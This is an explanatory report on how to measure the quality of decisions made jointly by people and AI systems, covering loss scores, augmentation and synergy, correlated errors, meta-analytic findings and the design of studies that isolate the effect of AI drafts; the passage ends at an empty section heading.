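# Measuring the quality of joint human-AI decisions

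## What a joint human-AI decision is and how it is scored

A joint human-AI decision is a decision or document that a person and an AI system produce together. Often the AI writes a draft, and a professional checks it, edits it where needed and signs it. Radiology departments, translation agencies and law firms use some version of this process.

The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared a typical product in July, See-Mode Technologies' SMART-B, which analyses breast ultrasound images. The software marks a suspicious lesion, describes its shape, orientation and margin in standard terms, and gives it a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast finding is. It then generates a report. A qualified physician reviews the report, can change anything in it, and approves the final version.

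The draft is the software's report before the physician acts on it. The physician is the reviewer, and the report the physician approves is the joint result, even if it is unchanged from the draft. A draft can also be as short as a single recommended answer.

### Approving, editing and deciding with advice

The word "review" covers three jobs that people often confuse. The narrowest is approving or rejecting, as when a claims officer can only accept or refuse a proposed payout. Whatever happens to the refused cases is also part of the joint result. If the officer decides those cases from scratch, every joint result is either the proposed payout or the officer's own answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, reserve the word "reliance" for this kind of choice between two answers. The joint result of such a choice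 is always wrong when both answers are wrong.

Editing removes that limit. A radiologist can keep most of a draft, correct one sentence and add a finding, producing a report that neither the radiologist nor the AI would have written alone. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied an AI drafting system in live use across 12 hospitals. The draft appeared in the reporting software within seconds of the image, and radiologists verified and edited it much as they would a trainee's report.

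In the remaining arrangement, the person must give their own answer, with the AI's recommendation as one input. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and most experiments on how well people use AI advice take this form. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and resisted bad advice. Twenty of them used a sequential protocol, in which the participant typically answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Only four showed the advice from the start (some studies did both). Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

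That differs considerably from giving a physician a finished draft on the screen. The manufacturer of SMART-B intends physicians to use it while they read the images, so they may never form a view without the software's influence. SMART-B also combines two arrangements, since its marks on the image serve as advice and its report is a draft for the physician to edit. A finding from one arrangement may well hold in another, but researchers have to show that it does.

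### Three scores

Scoring starts with a loss, a number that expresses how bad a single result is when set against the reference standard, meaning an independent judgement of what the correct result was. The simplest loss is 0 for a right result and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging over n cases gives the score:

L = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(resultᵢ, standardᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on a single case. With the 0-or-1 loss, L is the error rate.

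The rest of this report depends on computing this average three times over the same cases. The human-alone score uses the results the same person would produce without the draft. The AI-alone score uses the unreviewed drafts. The joint score uses the final results after review. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the person alone gets 150 wrong, the unreviewed drafts get 100 wrong, and the two together get 58 wrong. The three losses are 0.150, 0.100 and 0.058. Researchers call the result augmentation when the joint loss is below the human-alone loss, and synergy or complementarity when it is below both the human-alone and AI-alone losses.

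Counting every error as 1 is often a poor choice. If a missed cancer counts as 10 and a needless biopsy as 1, a reader with 5 missed cancers and 45 needless biopsies per 1,000 cases has an average loss of 0.095. A reader with 15 of each has a higher loss, 0.165, despite making fewer errors (30 against 50). Two evaluations that use different losses can therefore rank the same process differently without either containing a mistake, so anyone interpreting a joint score needs to know which loss was used.

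The scores are also hard to obtain. Ferrario and colleagues point out that they depend on knowing the correct answers, so they can only be calculated after the fact and can't help a reviewer decide which draft to trust today. The AI-alone score is easy to get because it only takes a saved copy of each draft. The human-alone score is harder because, once a reviewer has seen the draft, nobody can observe what that reviewer would have written without it.

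Organisations sometimes use the share of drafts that reviewers accept to judge decision quality, because they already have that figure. Raees and Papangelis explain that agreement with the AI is no substitute for measuring quality, because it doesn't show whether the AI was right or whether its advice changed anything. In the example above, a reviewer who accepts every draft agrees with the AI 100% of the time and passes on all 100 errors.

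### Why the joint score needs its own measurement

The joint score can't in general be worked out from the person's and the AI's separate scores. Both tables below describe a person who gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong and an AI whose drafts are wrong in 100. The number of joint errors need not fall between 100 and 150, or equal the 15 that multiplying the two error rates would give.

*Mostly separate errors*

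| | Draft right | Draft wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Person wrong | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Mostly shared errors*

| | Draft right | Draft wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 825 | 25 | 850 |
| Person wrong | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose the reviewer either accepts the draft or substitutes their own answer. The choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of the two is right, which happens in 220 cases (85 plus 135) if the errors are mostly separate and in 100 cases (25 plus 75) if they are mostly shared. A reviewer who picks the right answer in three quarters of those cases ends up with 70 errors in the first situation and 100 in the second. Joint accuracy is therefore 93% when errors are mostly separate and 90% when they are mostly shared, even though the drafts and the reviewer are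 each as accurate in one situation as in the other. Sending out the drafts unread would also give 90%.

The reviewer's judgement matters as much as the overlap. A reviewer who picked correctly at every disagreement would leave 15 errors with separate errors and 75 with shared ones. A reviewer who tossed a coin at every disagreement would leave 125 in both cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show that if the choice is random, joint accuracy is the average of the two separate accuracies, whatever the overlap. So a person does not improve joint accuracy just by making different mistakes from the AI. The person also has to recognise which drafts are wrong, and do so better than a policy of accepting every draft, which already picks the right answer in 61% of the disagreements in the first table and 75% in the second.

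The joint total of 58 from the earlier example is possible under the first table, but it is possible under the second only if the reviewer can edit a draft into an answer that neither party had alone.

Researchers usually express the overlap as a correlation between the two parties' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they fall on the same cases. For error rates e₁ and e₂ and correlation ρ, Guo and colleagues give the share of cases that both get wrong as

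e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

which puts ρ at 0 in the first table and at about 0.56 in the second. They also derive a threshold of correlation above which no rule that works from the two answers and the stated confidence behind them can beat the better party. Their simple formula for that threshold is exact only for parties close to guessing, so it gives no usable cut-off for a skilled professional and a good model. Nor does the result cover people who generate new answers by working with the AI.

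Measured correlations between people and models tend to fall between the two tables. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, correlations were 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 among the models. A human reviewer is therefore potentially a more useful check on a model than a second model would be.

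In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and models to 3,957 questions about checking AI output, such as whether a reply is deceptive or a plan unsafe. Committees of three people working alone got 62.5% right, and Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, got 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the model was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to capture this gain with automatic rules that chose between the answers using signals such as stated confidence. Across 260 configurations, the best rule in each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single party.

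One explanation is that a chooser needs some visible sign of which answer to distrust, and the type of case can be such a sign. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a 2022 result by Donahue and colleagues, who sort cases into types, each with its own error rate for the person and for the AI. In this framework, the pair cannot beat the better party if one of them is at least as good on every type, or if both have the same error rate on all types. Anyone planning a review process can check this early by breaking down the person's and the AI's separate scores by type of case.

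The tables also omit the effect of seeing a draft, which changes people's answers, because they use answers given without one. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the model got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the questions that it got right. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish cause. Still, accuracy fell on the questions where a reviewer is most needed, and the overall average barely reflected that drop.

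*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly divides the influences on the joint result into how much new information the AI adds and how well the person uses it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who uses it badly. She treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when much of it is the same, so she counts the shared part twice. As a result, a better AI can make the joint decisions less accurate. For a person who is right 84.1% of the time alone and already holds four fifths of the AI's evidence, the paper's formula gives a slightly lower accuracy of 83.8% with an AI that is right 58.8% of the time, and 83.5% with one that is right 69.1% of the time.

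People can also give an AI's information too little weight. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two AI models, would have done better by itself.

### What review requirements take for granted

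Many laws and company policies require a person to review what an AI produces. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it automatically. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, when customers use its models for medical, legal, credit or certain other recommendations, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" each one and have authority to change it.

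Neither text sets a measure of whether review improves the results. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such government policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In terms of the three scores, this assumes that the joint loss is lower than the AI-alone loss. Review can have other purposes. Anthropic's policy also makes the qualified person responsible for what is delivered, which may be worth having even if accuracy stays the same. But where the stated aim is fewer harmful errors, as in Article 14, allowing reviewers to override drafts does not show that they override the right drafts.

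A good result may not last, either. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion in which Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations, information and decisions at the Wharton School, argued that better AI weakens workers' incentive to inspect it. Workers see that careful checks will rarely find an error, so they put in less effort, and it costs the employer more to keep them checking.

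## Choosing what to compare the joint result with

How well a review process appears to work depends on what its joint score is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

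On the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. On the hotel review task, they were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A vendor could truthfully report only the gain, and a manager who wants to end human review could report only the loss.

The right comparison depends on the alternatives available. If the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, the joint result should be compared with the person working alone, which tests for augmentation. If the organisation is free to use either party by itself, the joint result should be compared with the better of the two, which tests for synergy. An organisation that can't drop the AI but could drop the reviewer should compare the joint score with the AI-alone score, whichever party is stronger. When the two parties perform similarly and there are few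 cases, the higher score may be partly luck, so choosing the better party after seeing the results makes the baseline for synergy slightly too high.

A more demanding comparison is with the best result anyone could have reached by combining what the person and the AI knew. This comparison needs more data than the other two, and few studies make it.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions or measures, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes.

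They used Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a shortfall of about 2.3 percentage points.

That was the average result for synergy (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The joint result was clearly better than that of people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). This augmentation figure may be somewhat inflated, because tests for publication bias suggested that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. The same tests showed no sign of this bias for synergy.

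Results varied widely around the averages. Sampling error did not explain 97.7% of the variation in the synergy figures, but two features of the experiments accounted for part of it.

Synergy varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks, based on 34 effect sizes, was not (its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, made the stronger claim that in many creative tasks the combinations often did better than either humans or AI alone. Editing AI drafts is closer to the creation tasks, where the evidence of a gain was promising but limited.

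The other feature was whether people or the AI performed better alone. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people did and −0.54 when the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be so, but part of the pattern comes from the baseline. When people were stronger, augmentation and synergy both compared the joint result with people working alone, so people's gain was also 0.46. When the AI was stronger, people gained more, 0.74 over working alone, but synergy was negative because it compared the joint result with the AI's better performance.

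If that holds, better AI should make augmentation easier to find and synergy harder to find. The 2024 meta-analysis can't test this on current models because it stops in June 2023 and mostly covers systems that classify or predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss, which is some sign that the losses were fading.

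A later synthesis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but synergy was again negative, at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Without the experiments that had outlying results, synergy averaged −0.20. The two syntheses share almost no studies and their intervals overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that synergy is becoming rarer.

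Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with generative AI than without it, but not whether people using it do better than the AI alone.

*AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In the earlier meta-analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance. The newer finding still needs to be tested in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the analysis made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

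AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, so it can update itself as studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but the checks were small. *AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed work, so evidence on the newest models is added late.

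### Objections to the averages

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, one reviewer argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare failures, which an average doesn't capture. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The reviewer was criticising a first version that used a ratio of average scores. The authors later replaced the ratio with Hedges' g, but the objection still applies because g also compares averages.

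Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point, and wrote that review may be worth keeping even where the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average, provided reviewers prevent some of the rare, very costly errors. They suggested weighting errors by their expected cost, but this only helps if the test contains those rare errors. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases will seldom appear in a session of 30, the median length in the studies they had collected.

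Another reviewer objected to the term "weak synergy", the original name for a gain over the person alone. The reviewer argued that when a strong AI improves a weaker person's results, the AI's own results don't benefit, and that the same could be said of Google or Photoshop. The authors renamed it "augmentation". The change matters to anyone buying a review process, because augmentation can appear even when the people reviewing drafts make them worse on balance, as in the hotel task.

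The experiments also may not have given people a fair chance. The median of 30 comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined the same 74 studies. The typical study had a single session, no practice, and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although the interval for the difference just included zero.

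The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones accompanied wrong answers. However, the 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes and has a wide interval, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. A reviewer who never learns which edits were right is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

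Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that some experiments on AI advice don't give participants enough information to identify the correct answer, even with perfect reasoning. A participant in such an experiment may fail to beat the AI despite good judgment.

### The best use of both parties' information

To separate poor judgement from a lack of anything to gain, an evaluator has to estimate how good the joint result could have been. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to do this. (This is a different paper from the one by Guo, Wu and Yiu on correlated errors.) They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how these relate to the truth, and picks whichever answer has the better expected score. The framework compares four scores,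 and higher is better, as with accuracy:

| Symbol | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R∅ | The better party alone (the baseline) | 0.86 |
| R | The ideal decision-maker (the rational benchmark) | 0.94 |
| Rm | An ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer as often as the real reviewer did | 0.92 |
| B | The real joint result | 0.88 |

The possible gain is the distance from the baseline to the benchmark:

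Δ = R − R∅

In the example, Δ is 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08. The shortfall of the real reviewer then splits into two parts, each a share of the possible gain:

Reliance loss = (R − Rm)/Δ = (0.94 − 0.92)/0.08 = 25%

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B)/Δ = (0.92 − 0.88)/0.08 = 50%

The reviewer realised the remaining 25% of the gain, (B − R∅)/Δ. This process passes the synergy test, since 0.88 is above 0.86, but it leaves three quarters of the possible improvement unused.

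An example with 1,000 yes-or-no cases illustrates the two losses. The person and the draft are both right in 720 cases and both wrong in 60. They disagree in the other 220, where the draft is right in 140 and the person in 80. The draft alone therefore gets 860 right, and the person alone gets 800. If the case files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker gets 940.

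The real reviewer accepts the draft in 160 of the disagreements and is right to do so in 120. In the other 60 the reviewer keeps their own answer and is right in 40, for a total of 880 right answers. An ideal reviewer who also had to accept 160 drafts would accept all 140 right ones and 20 wrong ones, and would get 920. So the real reviewer loses 20 right answers by accepting too many drafts and another 40 by choosing the wrong ones to accept.

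A conventional count gives a different impression. It would find 40 wrong drafts accepted and 20 right drafts rejected, conclude that the main problem is over-reliance, and probably recommend more scepticism. But bringing acceptances down from 160 to the ideal 140 could recover at most 20 of the 60 lost answers. To recover the rest, the reviewer needs help telling good drafts from bad ones. (Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" for an acceptance rate above the ideal one, whereas the conventional count applies it to single cases.)

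They found this pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that the pairs had captured only a small part of the possible gain. People did accept the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this explained little of the shortfall, most of which was discrimination loss.

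In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was barely above the AI-alone score. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting synergy. The two loss percentages also become unstable in such cases because Δ is close to zero, so an evaluator should report the four scores next to them. When the joint result falls below the baseline, the realised share is negative and the losses add up to more than 100%.

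R is the hardest quantity to estimate. With real documents or images, nearly every case is unique, so the data can't show how often the draft would be right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range. For the upper end, they assume the ideal decision-maker could settle every disagreement, as in the example above. For the lower end, they group similar cases, find the better party for each group, and check on held-out data that the groups aren't so small that they fit chance patterns. They then resample the data to see how much the results vary.

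The method is demanding because it requires the person's own answer to each case before they see the AI's, and a final answer that matches one of the two. Editing can produce something better than both starting points, so R is not an upper limit for edited documents.

### Why confidence alone can't guarantee a gain

The ideal decision-maker knows how often each party is right when they disagree. Real reviewers usually have much less information, perhaps their own sense of certainty and a confidence score from the AI. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) asked whether a rule that uses only these confidence levels can be safe.

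The theorem makes generous assumptions. The task is a yes-or-no classification, every error counts the same, and each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90% are positive. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a final answer. A rule counts as reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the setting. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy, but the theorem shows that only rules that always follow the same party meet it, with an exception for complete certainty.

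A made-up example shows what goes wrong. A person and an AI each assess 1,000 cases, and each gives every case a probability of either 90% or 20%:

| Person | AI | Cases | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 450 | 450 |
| 90% | 20% | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 450 | 100 |

The person and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability to 500 cases, of which 450 are positive, and 20% to another 500, of which 100 are positive. Working alone, each gets 850 of the 1,000 cases right.

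Suppose the rule is to follow whoever is more confident. At every disagreement, the rule follows the party at 90%, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. The joint answer is then "yes" in 100 cases where the truth is "no", and the total falls to 800, worse than either party alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% and the same 100 mistakes. The 90% was accurate across all the cases that received it, but not in the cases where the other party disagreed. Peng and colleagues prove that a damaging example of this kind exists for every rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same party.

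The theorem rules out a guarantee that combining judgements will work. It doesn't show how often the bad settings occur in practice, so it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails. Several approaches also remain possible.

One option is to let a single party decide unless the other is completely certain. Peng and colleagues give the example of automated line calls in tennis. In document review, the draft would stand unless the reviewer was certain that it was wrong. Being 95% sure wouldn't be enough, because the reviewer may be right far less than 95% of the time when the AI disagrees. Most professionals are sometimes wrong when they feel certain, so in practice even this rule offers less than the theorem guarantees.

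Combining answers can also work when errors are independent, as when a majority of independent jurors outperforms any one of them, but nobody can generally ensure that a person and an AI err independently. Collecting records is more practical. In the example, anyone who had logged past disagreements would know that the correct answer in those cases was always "no", and would get 900 right. An organisation can build such a log by saving the reviewer's own answer, the draft and the correct answer once it is known for each case. A reviewer who notices a disagreement can also look for new evidence in the case. The theorem doesn't cover this because its rules use only the stated probabilities.

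### The size and cost of the gain

A process that achieves synergy may still not be a good one. Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy should not be the only criterion, partly because it is relative. Two parties who are both bad at a task can achieve it by doing slightly better together. Nobody can achieve it with an AI that makes no errors, even though a person who accepted all of that AI's answers would always be right. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients or customers.

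Synergy also ignores what the improvement costs. Ferrario and colleagues measure the gain as the better party's loss minus the joint loss, then subtract the cost of achieving it:

net gain = min(L_human, L_AI) − L_joint − λc

Here c is the amount of resources the interaction uses, such as staff hours, and λ is the reduction in loss that the institution requires for each unit of c.

In the previous section's example of 1,000 cases, the joint results contained 58 errors, 42 fewer than the unreviewed drafts. At three minutes a case, review takes 50 hours, so each hour prevents 0.84 errors. This synergy wouldn't justify the review time for an institution that expects each hour to prevent at least one error, but it would for one that accepts one error prevented every two hours. The formula doesn't determine λ, which depends on how bad the errors are and what else the reviewers could be doing.

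Ferrario and colleagues describe a hypothetical forensic laboratory in which a certified examiner and a speaker-recognition tool both perform well and usually agree. Working together improves accuracy slightly, but every additional check takes scarce expert time and needs documentation that will withstand cross-examination, which delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory therefore has good reason not to pursue the improvement. They advise regulators not to make synergy a compliance target, and designers to report how large the gain is, how stable it is over time and what resources it takes to sustain.

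## Designing a study that isolates the effect of the draft

To attribute a difference in scores to the draft, an evaluator has to compare results that differ only in whether the reviewer had a draft. Once a reviewer has read the draft for a case, the results without a draft have to come from other reviewers, other cases or another occasion, and each of these differences can distort the comparison.

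### Choosing the arms

The simplest study compares two groups of reviewers, called arms, one with the draft and one without it. Measuring the AI alone doesn't usually require a third arm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that a tool can run on cases where reviewers don't see its output, so there are drafts to score in both arms.

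The arm without the draft should reflect what reviewers would otherwise do. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had three readers report on 20 chest CT scans. In the arm without AI, the readers edited a standard template for a normal scan, as radiologists commonly do. Giving them a blank page would probably have made the draft look more useful than it was.

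The draft should be the only difference between the arms of the study. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes software that flagged scans with a suspected tear in the aorta and moved them to the top of the worklist. Comparing this with ordinary reading can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the new order. A third arm, with flags but the usual order, could have separated the two.

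Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, which shrinks the measured effect. The AI model can also change partway through a study, so that early and late participants use different versions of it. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) lists both among the problems that 16 practitioners described. Using one version of the model for the whole study prevents the second problem, although the result may then describe a model that is no longer in use.

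### Randomising cases or people

If the evaluator randomises cases, each reviewer gets a draft for some cases and not for others. Careful and careless reviewers then contribute to both arms, so the differences between them largely cancel and the study needs fewer people. The weakness of this design is carry-over, since working with drafts can change how a reviewer handles the next case, whether or not it has a draft.

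Wang and Baiocchi calculated how far this can mislead in a task with yes-or-no answers. In one of their models, reviewers agree with the AI more often as they get used to it. In a long study, the measured gain in accuracy then differs from the gain under constant use by

−(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

where p is the share of cases with AI help, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is the extra agreement that constant use produces. Suppose reviewers get help on half the cases from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Seeing its answer raises their agreement with it by 10 percentage points at first, and constant use would add another 20. With constant use, accuracy would rise by 24 points (0.8 × 0.30). But reviewers who get help half the time acquire only half the habit, so the study finds a gain of 16 points.

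One model assumes that reviewers agree as readily with wrong answers as with right ones. In another, reviewers lose patience with the AI's mistakes and start to ignore it, so the study overstates the gain. An evaluator who doesn't know how reviewers' habits are changing can't tell which way to correct the result.

Randomising reviewers avoids mixing the two conditions, because each reviewer always has drafts or never does. It also measures the effect of giving everyone the drafts, which is usually what an organisation wants to know. But differences between reviewers no longer cancel, so the study needs many more reviewers. If colleagues influence each other's use of the AI, the evaluator may have to randomise whole teams or sites.

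Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of AI-assisted decisions. They used an AI tool to search for and screen the papers, and checked the extracted data by hand. Researchers randomised people in 69% of the trials, individual decisions in 19% and groups of people in 4%. Only 18.6% of the trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the help ended, although people used the AI more than once in all of them.

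Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure such changes. Some reviewers always have the AI and some never do, while others start or stop using it at staggered times. Reviewers who have just started using the AI show its immediate effect, and comparing them with long-term users shows how habit changes that effect. Reviewers who have just stopped using it show whether their unaided skill has changed.

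This design needs many reviewers. In simulations where agreement with the AI grew over time, it needed more than about 175 reviewers to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising cases did when carry-over was strong, and more than about 3,700 when carry-over was weak. A smaller organisation will usually do better to assign each reviewer to one condition throughout, although it won't learn how much of the effect comes from habit.

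### Reading the same case twice

Many radiology studies have the same people read the same cases with and without AI. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the standard format, the multi-reader multi-case study, which the FDA requires before some products reach the market. When every reader reads every case both ways, differences in reader skill and case difficulty cancel out, so a few readers can be enough to detect an effect.

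A second look can improve an answer even without AI help. Suppose AI help adds 5 points of accuracy and a second look adds 3. If everyone reads alone first and then with AI, the measured gain is 8 points.

Reversing the order for half the readers corrects for the benefit of a second look. Those who have AI help first score only 2 points higher with it than without it, because their unaided reading is now the second look. Averaging this with the other group's 8-point gain gives 5, the true effect. But readers may remember the AI's output. If that memory adds 2 points to the later unaided reading, the AI-first group shows no difference and the average falls to 4.

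Shuffling the cases doesn't change the order of the conditions. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, readers viewed videos of the bowel unaided, then viewed the same videos in random order with AI. The shuffling made individual cases harder to recall, but the AI reading always came second. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 7.7% of trials had this fixed order.

Researchers try to limit readers' memory of the cases with a washout, a gap between the two readings. *Bringing light to the reading room* used a gap of more than six months, citing a 2011 study in which readers recognised images shown again after a short period. Among the studies covered by *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, the gaps ran from one week to six months. Four studies had no gap and let readers revise their first answers with AI, and another four reported no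 safeguard. *Validation of digital microscopy* notes that a long washout makes the study longer. A longer study also gives the model, the readers and their working habits more time to change.

Acosta and colleagues avoided rereading by dividing their scans into two groups of ten, matched on patients' age and sex and on signs of complexity such as the number of findings. Each reader had drafts for one group and templates for the other. This design removes the memory problem, but each reader's two scores come from different scans, so any mismatch between the groups can look like an effect of the draft. Having other readers use the opposite assignment reduces that risk.

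### Answering first or starting from the draft

If reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's, the evaluator gets a human-alone result and a joint result for the same person and case, and can see exactly which answers changed. But reviewers also consider each case twice, and a reviewer who has already committed to an answer may defend it.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who judged afterwards. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in one experiment, but the difference was not significant in the other, larger one. Both experiments compared unaided judgements with aided ones, so they don't show that judging first improves the final decision.

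Asking first can also make people self-conscious. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this sequence partly because it made clear to workers that someone was tracking how often they adopted the AI's recommendations. That awareness suited a study of how workers want to appear to employers, but it would be an unwanted influence in a study of drafting.

If reviewers will start from a finished draft in daily work, they should also start from one in the study's main comparison. The results for humans working alone can come from other reviewers or other cases. A smaller group can answer before seeing the draft, to help explain why results changed.

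### Time limits

Without a time limit, reviewers can use the time a draft saves to check more carefully or to finish sooner. The evaluator then has to report time and accuracy together, because a gain in one can come with a loss in the other. A fixed time per case makes accuracy easier to compare, but it prevents the study from measuring time saved and can force reviewers to work at an unnatural pace. If the limit is much longer than the time reviewers get at work, the study will overstate how well they check.

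The capsule endoscopy study instead limited readers to 10 frames per second, because its software removed redundant images, which made it easier to miss something when reading fast. The limit protected accuracy, but the results may not apply to a clinic where readers can go faster.

### Natural or seeded errors

A good AI makes few errors, so its ordinary drafts may contain too few for a study to show how reviewers handle them. Researchers can solve this by seeding some drafts with known mistakes. Acosta and colleagues had GPT-4 write drafts based on the original radiologists' reports, then add one to three errors, such as false findings and omissions, to half of them. This let them control the number of added errors and know where each one was.

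Adding errors to the drafts makes the study less realistic. Invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own. The drafts without added errors were based on a human radiologist's findings, so they may also have been better than a real system's drafts. And if Gérard Cachon is right about incentives, reviewers who find an error in every other draft will check more closely than those who find one a week.

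The overall error rate in a seeded study depends on the share of drafts that are wrong, so it shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of the process. If reviewers miss the mistake in 40% of wrong drafts, missed mistakes affect 20% of all results when half the drafts are wrong, but only 2% when one draft in 20 is wrong. Rescaling the rate this way assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when errors are rare. A sensible compromise is to measure the system's natural errors first, then seed errors of the same types as sparsely as the sample size allows.

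### How many cases and reviewers

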